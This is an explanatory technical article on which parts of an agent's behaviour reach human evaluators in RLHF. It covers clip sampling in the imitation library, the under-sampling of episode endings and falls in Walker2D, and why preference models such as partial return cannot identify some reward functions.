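# Which parts of an agent's behavior human evaluators get to see

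## How an agent's behavior reaches a human evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system by having people judge samples of its behavior, so that it learns to do more of what they prefer. Researchers developed it on video games and simulated robots, and it later became a standard stage in training language models. The agent is the system being trained, a program that observes a situation, acts, observes the result and acts again. An evaluator is a person who compares, scores or ranks the agent's behavior.

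An agent can practice for hundreds or thousands of hours, so developers usually show evaluators only a small sample of its behavior, such as short clips from a game, two answers to the same question, or the finished result of a long job. Coverage is how likely each part of the behavior is to reach an evaluator. The worry is a lopsided sample, in which failures, endings, rare events or delayed consequences rarely appear; a small sample is not harmful in itself.

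### A robot that may fall

In the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, for example, an agent controls a flat two-legged robot in a physics simulator. The task is part of Gymnasium, a software library of practice tasks for agents. At each step, the agent receives 17 numbers describing the positions and speeds of the robot's body parts and outputs six numbers, the torques at the robot's joints. The simulator then advances by 0.008 seconds. Each step is called a transition and consists of a state, the action taken and the next state. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or the run is cut off.

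A Walker2D episode ends at once if the robot's torso drops below 0.8 meters, rises above 2 meters or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). This is called termination because the ending results from what happened in the episode. If the robot is still on its feet after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, an outside limit stops the run, which is called truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that success can also terminate an episode. Because the robot can fall at any moment, Walker2D is a variable-length task, meaning that its episodes can terminate after different numbers of steps.

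Programmers have often confused the two endings. Older versions of the library merged them in a single "done" signal and recorded the difference only in a side field that many people never read. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, this led to errors in training, since no further reward can follow a terminal state, while a robot stopped by the clock would have gone on earning it. When the foundation's developers checked four popular tutorials in July 2022, only one handled the difference correctly. The confusion also affects coverage, because evaluators can't pick out the falls in a log that records only "done".

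### Learning from comparisons

Walker2D comes with a built-in score for staying upright and moving forward. For many tasks nobody can write such a score down, and human comparisons take its place. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the procedure that most later work follows:

1. The agent acts, and a program records what it does.
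2. The program cuts two clips from the recordings. A clip is a stretch of one episode, usually of fixed length (papers also say segment or fragment). These clips lasted one to two seconds.
3. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
4. The developers' software fits a reward model to the answers. A reward model is a learned function that predicts evaluators' judgments, here by giving a number to every step.
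5. The agent trains to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. Its new behavior supplies the next clips.

All of this runs at the same time, so the reward model keeps changing while the agent learns from it.

A person's choice concerns a whole clip, but the agent needs a number for each step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

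$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and ≻ means "preferred to". The letters o and a stand for what the agent observed and did at step t, and the raised 1 or 2 marks the clip. The reward model is r̂, where the hat marks an estimate. Σ adds up the estimates over all steps of a clip. This sum is the clip's partial return, which excludes rewards before and after the clip. The exponential function, exp, turns each sum into a positive number, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1. P̂ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip.

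Suppose the reward model gives one clip of the walking robot a total of 3 and another a total of 1. The formula predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring clip 88 percent of the time. With equal totals, the prediction is 50 percent. Fitting means adjusting r̂ to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In this example, it is about 0.13 if the person picks the clip with 3 and about 2.13 if they pick the other. As safeguards, Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models and assumed that one answer in ten was a random click.

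The sum includes only the steps in the clip, and the paid evaluators were likewise instructed to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Under the instructions for Atari games, a clip that might contain even one frame of the agent dying was "definitely bad", but if the agent was already dead when the clip began, evaluators were to treat its play as average. The same death could therefore count heavily or not at all, depending on where the program cut the clip.

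### How much of the behavior people saw

For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons per run. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps:

$$5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25 = 275{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

The agent trained for 50 million steps, and evaluators saw at most about 0.55 percent of them. At 15 steps per second, that is five hours of footage out of roughly 39 days of continuous play. The true share was somewhat lower, because clips can overlap and 500 of the comparisons showed an untrained network. The researchers also asked for fewer and fewer comparisons as training went on, so evaluators saw a much smaller share of later behavior than of early behavior.

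The reward model still scored all 50 million steps, extrapolating from the clips people had judged to the 99 percent that nobody watched. This can work well, since a model trained on clips of stumbles may also give a low score to a fall that no one has labeled. So a failure that evaluators never saw is a gap in coverage, but it is not by itself evidence of harm. To show harm, an experimenter has to change what evaluators see and measure whether the trained agent gets better or worse.

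### Seven filters

A fall by the walking robot has to pass through seven separate filters before a human judgment of it can influence the reward model.

| Filter | What lets the fall through | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | The robot falls while the program is recording | Do rare failures happen at all during data collection? |
| Stored | The record includes the fall | Does the saved data keep the last step and the reason for the ending? |
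| Eligible | The sampling code can cut a clip containing the fall | Do endings and short episodes have a fair chance? |
| Selected | The program picks this clip from the candidates | Does the selection rule favor failures or avoid them? |
| Displayed | The fall is visible on the screen | Does the view include what an evaluator needs, such as context and consequences? |
| Judged | The evaluator gives a verdict | Can people recognize the failure, and do they answer? |
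| Kept | The verdict stays in the training data | Do the rules for cleaning data discard judgments about failures? |

An agent's behavior depends on its skill and its environment. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that an untrained agent moving at random visits few kinds of situation. PEBBLE, one of the training methods they tested, therefore has the agent practice varied behavior before anyone compares clips. Task designers also decide how a task can end. Christiano and colleagues, for example, removed terminations from their test tasks.

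Which steps are stored depends partly on the learning algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes algorithms that learn only from fresh transitions from those that reuse old ones from a replay buffer. But a stored step is not always eligible to be shown to an evaluator. Lee and colleagues put all experience into one buffer and drew pairs of clips from it, but never compared clips of different lengths. *SENIOR* (2025), in an overview of selection methods, describes another scheme that takes clips from recent experience. Under that scheme, an early mistake stops being eligible once it is no longer recent, even if no one ever looked at it.

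Christiano and colleagues drew about ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they showed to human evaluators. They showed the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most, a method known as disagreement sampling. For a full Atari run, this means about 55,000 candidate pairs, which cover at most 5.5 percent of the training steps.

A video clip doesn't show an evaluator everything. Christiano and colleagues covered the score in the Atari games with a black rectangle because they wanted the reward model to learn from the play itself. In the robot tasks, the standard reward includes a penalty for large torques. They dropped that penalty because viewers cannot see how hard a robot's motors are working.

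Evaluators cannot always judge the clips they see. The instructions for a pendulum-balancing task included a warning to expect many "can't tell" answers because the pendulum would be off the side of the screen. Christiano and colleagues left every pair marked "can't tell" out of their database but kept ties. They held back about 37 percent of the judgments from each reward model's training and used them to check its predictions. In the Atari runs, training also used only the latest 3,000 judgments.

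### Not shown, or shown but not labeled

Behavior that no evaluator saw and behavior that an evaluator saw but did not label are both missing from the final dataset, so they look the same there. *TED-On* (2019) reviews the separate names that survey researchers give to the corresponding losses. Coverage error arises when the list from which a pollster draws people omits part of the population, and it exists before anyone draws a sample. (For agents, "coverage" is used more broadly and also includes the selection of clips.) Sampling error comes from picking only some of the people on the list. Nonresponse occurs when a person the pollster picked refuses to answer.

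If the sampling code can never produce a clip that contains a fall, hiring more evaluators will not help, and the developers have to change the code. If evaluators see falls and click "can't tell", the code is fine, and a longer clip, another camera angle or a better set of answers might solve the problem. The developers can also count these skipped clips if they log them.

Evaluators may be especially likely to skip comparisons in which both clips show failures. Lee and colleagues ran their benchmark on synthetic labels, which are computed from a known reward function instead of collected from people. One of their simulated evaluators discards a pair when both clips earn less than a set amount of reward, on the assumption that a real person would see no desired behavior in either and decline to compare them. Such an evaluator could discard a pair of clips that both show the agent falling,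 so neither fall would appear in the data. This rule is a modeling assumption, not a measurement of how often people skip such pairs.

### The same filters for language models

With a language model, the prompt replaces the starting state and a response replaces the clip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They treated each response as a complete episode that ends once the model has answered the prompt and received a reward, which excludes whatever the user does with the answer afterwards. They fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula again, using one score per response instead of a sum over steps.

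The filtering starts with the prompts. Most of them came from people trying the models on an OpenAI test page, and none came from customers' finished products. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and accepted at most 200 prompts per user. For each remaining prompt, an evaluator ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs of responses to compare. Evaluators could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

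*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the later filters of a large public dataset from NVIDIA. Wang and colleagues first removed potentially unsafe tasks. Evaluators then saw two responses from different models and judged only the last turn of a conversation. Three to five people rated each pair. Wang and colleagues deleted a pair if even one rater answered that neither response was valid, or if the raters disagreed strongly. They released 40,476 samples, including ties, but did not train their reward models on the ties. Because of the rule about invalid responses, the dataset loses prompts on which both models failed outright, even though people saw and recognized the failure.

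*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports counts at several of these filters. The researchers tested whether people like a chatbot's answers better when it draws on stored facts about them. For each participant, they generated 100 pairs of answers, one using those facts and one not. A language model screened the pairs, and each participant saw the 15 in which memory made the most substantial difference. Participants gave 972 judgments. The researchers removed 151 for failed attention checks and similar problems, then built their reward model on the 291 clear preferences among the remaining 821, or 30 percent of all judgments. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9 percent. Because these percentages come from pairs chosen for large differences, they may not hold for the other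 85 pairs per person, which no participant saw.

Public preference datasets typically contain the prompts, the responses and the verdicts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that these datasets often lack detailed records of how tasks reached the evaluators, and usually lack records of what those evaluators had seen before. Commercial practice is even harder to reconstruct. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Lambert also thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on human judgments that never went into a final model. For the newest models, it is unknown what share of the verdicts came from humans rather than other AI systems.

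## What clip-sampling code leaves out: episode endings and short episodes

Companies rarely publish how they choose the behavior their evaluators see, but the sampling code in open-source libraries is public. One such library, *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), is used to train agents from demonstrations or comparisons. By default, its RandomFragmenter component cuts the clips and determines whether an event in the stored data, such as a fall, can appear in one at all.

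### How RandomFragmenter cuts clips

The library first gathers recordings. According to imitation's source code, it uses only finished episodes and starts with the newest. With the default settings, it stops once it has about as many steps as the clips will contain in total. RandomFragmenter then cuts clips of L steps, where L is 100 by default:

1. It removes every episode shorter than L and writes the number of removed episodes to a log.
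2. It picks one of the remaining episodes at random, with a probability proportional to the episode's length.
3. It picks a starting step at random. Every start that leaves room for a full clip has the same chance.
4. It copies L steps, plus the state that follows the last of them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has enough clips, then pairs them up in the order it drew them.

The imitation documentation warns of two biases in this procedure. Steps near the beginning or end of an episode appear in fewer clips than other steps, and episodes shorter than L never appear. The documentation doesn't quantify either bias, but both follow from the code.

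The library's only built-in source of judgments is synthetic labels. A developer who wants people to compare the clips has to write the code to collect their judgments. The calculations below therefore describe what human evaluators would see if they compared clips produced by the default code.

### The coverage of one step

Number the steps of an episode from 0 to n − 1. The last possible start for a clip is step n − L, so the episode yields n − L + 1 different clips. A clip includes step i if it starts at step i or at one of the L − 1 steps before it. Counting the possible starts in that range and dividing by the number of clips gives the coverage of step i:

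$$c(i) = \frac{\min(i,\; n-L) - \max(0,\; i-L+1) + 1}{n-L+1}$$

This is the probability that a clip from this episode shows step i.

An episode of 500 steps yields 401 clips of 100 steps. A step in the middle appears in 100 of them (25 percent), but the last step appears in only one (0.25 percent). Coverage climbs steadily over the first 100 steps, stays level for about 300, and then declines at the same rate, so the tenth step from the end is in ten clips. When a walking robot falls and the episode terminates, only the last clip shows the state that triggered the termination.

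imitation's tutorial on balancing a pendulum uses episodes of 200 steps and clips of 100. Each episode yields 101 clips, of which 100 contain a given middle step and one contains the last step. The first round of the tutorial draws 40 clips, and there is a 67 percent chance that none of them reaches the end of an episode. That does no damage here, because the clock stops every run at step 200 and nothing special happens at that moment. In Walker2D, the last step of an episode may be the fall.

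### Eighty falls in a hundred episodes

Suppose a walking robot completes 100 episodes. It falls in 80 of them, and the clock stops the other 20 after 500 steps.

If every fall comes at step 60 and clips last 100 steps, RandomFragmenter discards all 80 failed episodes, and evaluators see only the 20 in which the robot did not fall. The log would record that 80 episodes were discarded, but not that they were the failures.

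With clips of 25 steps, the failed episodes become eligible. They contain 4,800 of the 14,800 recorded steps, and each yields 36 clips, one of which includes the final failing step:

$$\frac{80 \times 60}{80 \times 60 + 20 \times 500} \times \frac{1}{60 - 25 + 1} = \frac{4{,}800}{14{,}800} \times \frac{1}{36} \approx 0.9\%$$

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons for each of their robot tasks. At this rate, about 13 of the 1,400 clips in such a set would show the end of a fall.

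| Falls come at step | Clip length | Clips from failed episodes | Clips showing the final failing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 25 | 32% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 44% | 44% |
| 120 | 100 | 49% | 2.3% |

In the third row, an episode exactly as long as a clip yields a single clip, which always includes the fall. If the robot falls one step sooner, evaluators see no falls, and if it lasts 20 steps longer, the share drops from 44 percent to 2.3 percent. A robot that gradually learns to stay up longer could pass through all three situations during one training run, with no change to the sampling code.

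The 0.9 percent figure is low partly because only 80 of the 14,800 steps are final failing steps. If every step had the same coverage, 13.5 percent of the 25-step clips would still include one. The sampling rule accounts for the remaining factor of 15. In general, RandomFragmenter shows the last step of an eligible episode L(n − L + 1)/n times less often than equal coverage would.

A failure can also be visible before the last step. With 25-step clips, about 9 percent of all clips contain at least one of the last ten steps before a fall, so an evaluator might notice the robot tipping over. But in Walker2D, ten steps last only 0.08 seconds. The bias does much more harm when a failure is sudden than when it builds up slowly.

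Disagreement sampling doesn't solve the problem, because in imitation it only chooses among candidate pairs that RandomFragmenter has already cut. It might favor the few candidates that show a fall, but if the falls come at step 60 and clips last 100 steps, no candidate shows one.

### Why many test tasks have no terminations

Researchers seldom run this code on tasks like the one in the example, because many experiments on learning from comparisons use tasks without terminations. Christiano and colleagues removed terminations from their tasks on the grounds that an episode's ending reveals information about the goal.

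If a reward model has learned nothing and gives every step a reward of +1, an agent in the ordinary version of Walker2D will still learn to balance, because the episode ends when it falls and it collects more reward by staying upright longer. An experimenter might wrongly credit the human evaluators for this behavior. With a reward of −1 per step, the same agent would learn to fall as quickly as possible.

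*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the first task, so the agent should keep moving between the two states, and −1 in the second, so it should end the episode. A learning method biased toward positive or negative rewards will do well on one task and badly on the other, regardless of what it has learned from its data.

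Popular practice tasks have the same weakness. In CartPole an episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. According to the imitation documentation, a reward model can solve either task by learning only whether rewards are positive or negative. The documentation also cites a test in which GAIL, a method for imitating experts, reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations.

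Christiano and colleagues used two methods to keep episode endings from giving the agent information about the task. In the robot tasks, they stopped ending the episode when the robot fell and instead added a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, the program still restarted the game after it ended, but the agent received no signal of lost lives or endings, so it experienced its play as one continuous episode. When the researchers used synthetic labels instead of human judgments, they added a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong.

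In the runs with human evaluators, the agent got information about its goal only from their judgments. The evaluators' instructions for judging the walking robot put movement to the right first, used the height of its center only to break ties, and did not mention falling. Evaluators who followed them literally would prefer a robot tumbling to the right over one standing still.

Removing terminations also removes most of the sampling bias against failures. If the robot falls at step 60 and the recording continues to step 500, a 25-step clip is exactly as likely to include the fall as a step in the middle of the recording, because there is enough footage on both sides of the fall. Evaluators can also see what the robot does on the ground.

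The library enforces this approach by default. Before cutting clips, it compares the lengths of the episodes it has collected and stops with an error if they differ. Users can switch off the check, and the documentation lists three situations in which that may be appropriate:

- They want to study the bias that terminations introduce.
- They are testing whether the software runs.
- The termination rule is trivial compared with the task, as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and an episode ends if it falls over.

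In the third case, RandomFragmenter would under-sample the robot's falls. According to the documentation, users should disclose the information leak in such work, but its warning about variable-length tasks does not specify which clips go missing.

The bias against failures should therefore appear mainly where someone has switched off the check, called RandomFragmenter directly (which has no such check), or written different code. When all episodes have the same length, the last steps still have low coverage, but they are just the moments before time ran out. Low coverage could still hide a delayed consequence, for example if a robot stacks blocks badly and the tower collapses just before the episode ends.

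### What happens to the final frame

Turning a variable-length task into a fixed-length one can also hide the ending. AutoResetWrapper, from imitation's sister project seals, restarts the task whenever an episode ends and gives the agent no signal that it ended. By default, it also moves the final observation out of the main record and into a side field, so the record jumps from the last moment before the ending to the first moment of the next attempt.

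*Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper* (PavelCz, 2022) proposed keeping each episode's final observation, and the project merged the change in January 2023. Users can now choose a setting that keeps this observation and adds a step for the restart, during which the agent's action has no effect. The default setting still discards the final observation.

imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, a tutorial, uses that default. It joins successive games of Asteroids into recordings of 100 steps and cuts them into clips of 10. If the agent's game ends halfway through a recording, 10 of the 91 possible clips include that step, which is full coverage. None of them includes the final frame. An evaluator might still work out what happened from the earlier frames or from the sudden jump. (The tutorial uses synthetic labels, so nobody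 actually watched these clips.)

Gymnasium offers a similar wrapper with two modes. One restarts the task on the step after an episode ends, which leaves the final observation in its usual place. The other restarts it immediately and moves the final observation to a separate field, which software that displays clips has to read in order to show it.

Some researchers leave the ending out on purpose. *PREDILECT* (2024), which combines comparisons with language, restarts the task when it reaches a terminal state and continues the same clip. The researchers considered ending the clip there and filling the rest with meaningless values, but decided against it because the filler would have leaked information about the terminal state.

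Evaluators may need to see an episode's ending to recognize a failure, but developers can show it to them while hiding it from the agent. The Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues came close to this, since evaluators could see and mark down a death that the agent received no signal of.

### Other code, and attempts to measure coverage

Other projects document their handling of endings less fully. B-Pref's public code, which reproduces the benchmark by Lee and colleagues and includes PEBBLE, lets users choose pairs at random, by disagreement, or by the reward model's uncertainty about the answer. Its instructions don't explain how it handles short or unfinished episodes. The question rarely comes up in these benchmarks because their simulated robot tasks normally run for a fixed number of steps.

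Some code deliberately excludes clips that terminate early. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) compares two rules for handling such clips in small grid worlds, using synthetic labels and three-step clips. Under the first rule, the program rejects any clip that terminates before its last step and draws another. Under the second, it keeps the clip and fills the remaining steps with an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. Under the first rule, evaluators could see an episode end on a clip's final step but never earlier in the clip.

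Datasets of existing comparisons pose a different problem, because nobody can calculate the coverage of a fall from the clips alone. The calculation also requires the rule used to cut the clips and the original episodes, or at least their lengths and how they ended. *PAWS* (2026), a recent method for learning from such datasets, assumes fixed-length clips from an "unknown data distribution", which is reasonable for a method that has to work on other people's data.

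No published audit appears to have counted how often endings occur in the clips that human evaluators watched. The closest example, from a different kind of training, is *Distilling Visual Agents from Limited Interaction Experience* (2026), which analyzes how often a training program draws each part of the recorded runs that a smaller model learns from. The program picks a run at random with equal probability, then picks a point within it, so a given point in a 10-step run comes up five times as often as one in a 50-step run. The paper calculates these expected frequencies from the sampling rule instead of counting actual draws. Anyone with access to the episodes and code behind a human-feedback dataset could calculate expected frequencies for its clips in the same way.

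*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that comparisons chosen to improve the reward model overall may be of little use for what the agent is currently learning. It does not establish how many episode endings the chosen clips contain.

### Ways to show more endings

Several changes to the sampling rule would make clips include endings more often. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which 80 episodes end in a fall at step 60 and 20 run for 500 steps. Each figure is the share of clips that show the final failing step.

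| Sampling rule | 25-step clips | 100-step clips |
|---|---|---|
| RandomFragmenter | 0.9% | 0% |
| RandomFragmenter, with all eligible episodes equally likely | 2.2% | 0% |
| Blank steps before each episode, with the clip's last step chosen at random | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Final frame repeated until step 500 | 4.2% | 12% |
| Final frame repeated until step 500, without clips that show only the repeated frame | 14% | 37% |
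| Blank steps before and after each episode, with all clips equally likely | 12% | 32% |
| One clip in five ends on a fall, the rest from RandomFragmenter | 21% | 20% |

Padding adds artificial steps to short episodes so that they can be sampled, but the position of those steps matters. d3rlpy, a library for training agents on stored data, cuts a stretch that ends at a chosen step and fills the front with zeros if the episode is too short. It also records which steps are real and whether the stretch ends in a termination. If a program picks the last step of each stretch at random, though, an episode's final step still appears in only one possible stretch. The same code would cover endings much better if the program often chose the final step deliberately.

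Padding an episode after it ends causes a different problem. seals includes a wrapper that repeats the final observation until time runs out. In the example with 100-step clips, 68 percent of all clips would then show only a robot frozen in mid-fall. A developer can filter these out, which raises the share of clips showing the final failing step from 12 to 37 percent. The developer must also choose a reward for the frozen steps, which the wrapper sets to zero by default. In a task where ordinary steps receive negative rewards, synthetic labels would then favor a robot that falls early.

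Anchoring a clip means fixing its position relative to an event, such as the end of an episode. *SkillMimic-V2* (2025), a method for teaching simulated characters from recorded movements, uses training clips that all run to the end of the recording. It also draws clips more often from places where the character performs poorly. The method does not involve human evaluators, but if clips were chosen for them in the same way, every clip would include an ending and difficult passages would appear more often.

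Stratified sampling sorts the clips into groups and draws a set number from each. A developer could reserve a fifth of all clips for falls, a fifth for successful endings, and the rest for ordinary behavior.

A quota can overrepresent episode endings. In the 25-step example, reserving one clip in five for falls puts the final failing step in 21 percent of clips, compared with 13.5 percent under equal coverage. Survey statisticians correct for deliberate oversampling by weighting each answer by one divided by its chance of selection. A developer could weight the evaluators' judgments the same way when fitting the reward model.

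Such weights can't fix RandomFragmenter's bias. A clip with no chance of being selected never gets a judgment to weight. Even with 25-step clips, weighting slightly lowers the share of clips showing the final failing step, from 0.9 to 0.65 percent. This is because RandomFragmenter picks a given clip from a 60-step episode about 1.6 times as often as a given clip from a 500-step episode, so weighting reduces the influence of the short, failed episodes.

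This happens because sampling every clip equally often doesn't show every step equally often. Without padding, a program can cover all the steps in an episode equally only by cutting it into back-to-back clips. The first step appears only in the first clip, so that clip alone must provide all of the first step's coverage. It gives the same coverage to every other step it contains, so another clip starting at any of those steps would show that step too often. The next clip must therefore start where the first one stops.

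*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in a simulation of blood sugar control, although it split episodes into clips to avoid running out of computer memory. It divided each 5,760-step episode into three clips of 1,920 steps and discarded clips made up entirely of absorbing-state steps, so any termination fell inside one of the remaining clips. This method requires the episode length to be a multiple of the clip length, or some padding at the end.

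The simplest remedy is to use clips shorter than the shortest failure. This also allows more comparisons for the same viewing time, because evaluators who watch N steps can compare N/(2L) pairs of L-step clips (*SP3O*, 2026). The 275,000 steps that people watched in each Atari run gave 5,500 comparisons with 25-step clips, but would have given only 1,375 with 100-step clips. But *SP3O* notes that the less evaluators see, the more their verdicts depend on guesses about how well things will go after the clip ends.

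## What theory says evaluators' choices cannot reveal

Even if a sampling rule gives every part of an episode a fair share of the clips, people's choices between those clips may not reveal what they want the agent to do. To study this, theorists imagine that evaluators compare every possible pair of clips infinitely many times, and ask whether the answers determine which behavior is best. If two reward functions lead to the same answers but call for different behavior, no learning method can tell from the answers which one the evaluators have in mind. Theorists call a model of human choice identifiable if no such pair of reward functions exists under it.

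### Partial return and regret

The formula that Christiano and colleagues fitted to people's choices rests on partial return, the sum of the rewards inside a clip. A shorter way to write it is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a rival model in which people judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. It uses V\*(s), the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state s onward if it acts perfectly. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

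$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

and the probability of preferring the first clip is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

Regret is the best return the agent could expect from the start of the clip, minus the sum of the reward it collected during the clip and the best return it could expect from the end. It is zero if every action was the best available, and each mistake adds to it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives an example in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A clip of two steps toward the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. The first has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two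 more to undo them.

Knox and colleagues' main illustration is a car near a brick wall. In one clip the car speeds toward the wall, and the clip stops just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, a crash is already likely when the clip begins, but the driver escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 100:

| | Clip that stops before the crash | Clip with the scrape |
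|---|---|---|
| Best possible future at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward inside the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible future at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The partial-return formula predicts that people will choose the car heading for the crash 73 percent of the time, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. The regret formula predicts that they will practically always choose the scrape. Most viewers would probably choose the scrape. If they do, and the developers' software assumes partial return, it can only attribute their choice to rewards inside the clip, so it will assign high or low rewards to the wrong steps.

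According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state, both run to the end of the episode and chance plays no part. Comparing whole episodes therefore removes much of the disagreement between the models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* favors whole episodes for this reason, but accepts that one judgment of a long episode gives little indication of which steps led to it.

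### A constant that cancels out

Take any reward function and add the same number c to the reward for every step. A clip of L steps gains cL, and so does the clip beside it:

$$\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r + cL\Big) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma_2} r + cL\Big) = \sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r$$

Under the partial-return model, every choice probability stays the same whatever the value of c, so no number of comparisons can reveal c.

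Adding a constant c to the reward for every step does no harm in a task whose episodes all have the same length, because every possible episode gains the same total. In a variable-length task it can reverse the goal, as in the two *DERAIL* tasks. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and the goal is five steps away. The direct route scores −5, and a 20-step route scores −20. If c is 2, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, so the direct route scores 5 and the longer route scores 20. The agent then does best by never reaching the goal.

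Showing evaluators more episode endings doesn't by itself reveal whether another ordinary step is better than no more steps. When all clips have the same number of steps, as RandomFragmenter's do, a constant added to every step's reward cancels in each comparison, even if one clip ends exactly on a fall. A reward model can still learn from such clips that the falling step is worse than an ordinary step.

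In practice, training always produces some value of c, since the reward model has to output definite numbers. Christiano et al. and Ouyang et al. normalized the rewards, while Lee et al. used a function that squeezes them into a fixed range. Knox et al. point out that these papers do not discuss what such choices assume about the goal. They make the same criticism of forcing every episode to a fixed length, which researchers commonly do without defending it as an answer to this problem.

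### Clips that run past the ending

Evaluators' choices can distinguish reward functions that differ by a constant c per step when one of the clips terminates early and its last steps show only an absorbing state. Knox and colleagues fix the reward in that state at zero and don't add the constant there. A clip with k steps before termination then gains only ck, while a clip of length L that doesn't terminate gains cL, so the two amounts no longer cancel.

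In one three-step clip, the agent reaches the goal on the first step, and in another clip from the same task, it keeps walking for all three.

| Reward per real step | Clip that ends after one step | Clip with three real steps | Predicted preference for the early ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| +1 | +1 | +3 | 12% |

Evaluators' answers can now show whether the agent should finish a task or keep going. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, learning with partial return did far worse without such clips.

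Fixing the reward at zero after a task ends assumes something the evaluators never confirmed, and Knox and colleagues doubt that people always treat that time as worth nothing. A robot that finishes a delivery early, for example, may be free to start another. Suppose an evaluator counts each free step as worth +1 and each working step as −1. Their answers would fit a reward of −2 per working step and zero afterward equally well, so the software would learn a penalty for working time twice as large as the evaluator's. The larger penalty suits a robot that does get another job, but a robot that sits idle afterward would hurry too much and might take risks to save time that the evaluator would not.

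The same assumption can distort how evaluators judge failures. If a robot falls and the screen goes blank, some may imagine it lying broken on the floor for the rest of the clip, and others may count only the fall.

### Routes longer than the clip

Partial return can also fail because the clips are too short to contain the choice that matters. Knox and colleagues proved this for error-free evaluators, who always choose the clip with the higher partial return and report a tie when the returns are equal.

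In the smallest example, an agent can either fail immediately and lose 10 points, or avoid the failure by taking two ordinary steps. The clips are one step long.

| | Ordinary step costs 4 | Ordinary step costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole alternative route | −8 | −12 |
| Failing at once | −10 | −10 |
| Best behavior | Take the route | Fail |
| Ordinary step compared with failing step | Ordinary step preferred | Ordinary step preferred |
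| Two ordinary steps compared with each other | Tie | Tie |

The last two rows cover every possible comparison, and the two columns match in both rows. Even a person who watched every clip in this task would not have told the software whether the agent should fail.

The construction works for any clip length L. The alternative route must take L + 1 steps, and the penalty for an ordinary step must be less than 10/L points so that a clip full of ordinary steps scores higher than an immediate failure. With two-step clips, for example, the route takes three steps. Taking it is better than failing if the penalty is 3 points per step and worse if it is 4, but two ordinary steps score higher than the failure in both cases.

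Evaluators' answers are more ambiguous for longer routes. With 25-step clips, all penalties between 0 and 0.4 per step produce the same answers. Those answers cannot show whether a 100-step route is worth taking, because it is worthwhile only when the penalty is below 0.1 per step. Short clips can therefore miss delayed consequences even when evaluators see every step that leads to them.

The software can use people's mistakes to work out how much worse the failing step is than an ordinary one. If people err as the logistic formula predicts, they will choose the failing step in about 2.5 of every 1,000 comparisons when an ordinary step has a penalty of 4, and in about 18 when the penalty is 6. This method needs a great many comparisons and assumes that the formula describes human error accurately, including for choices that people almost always get right.

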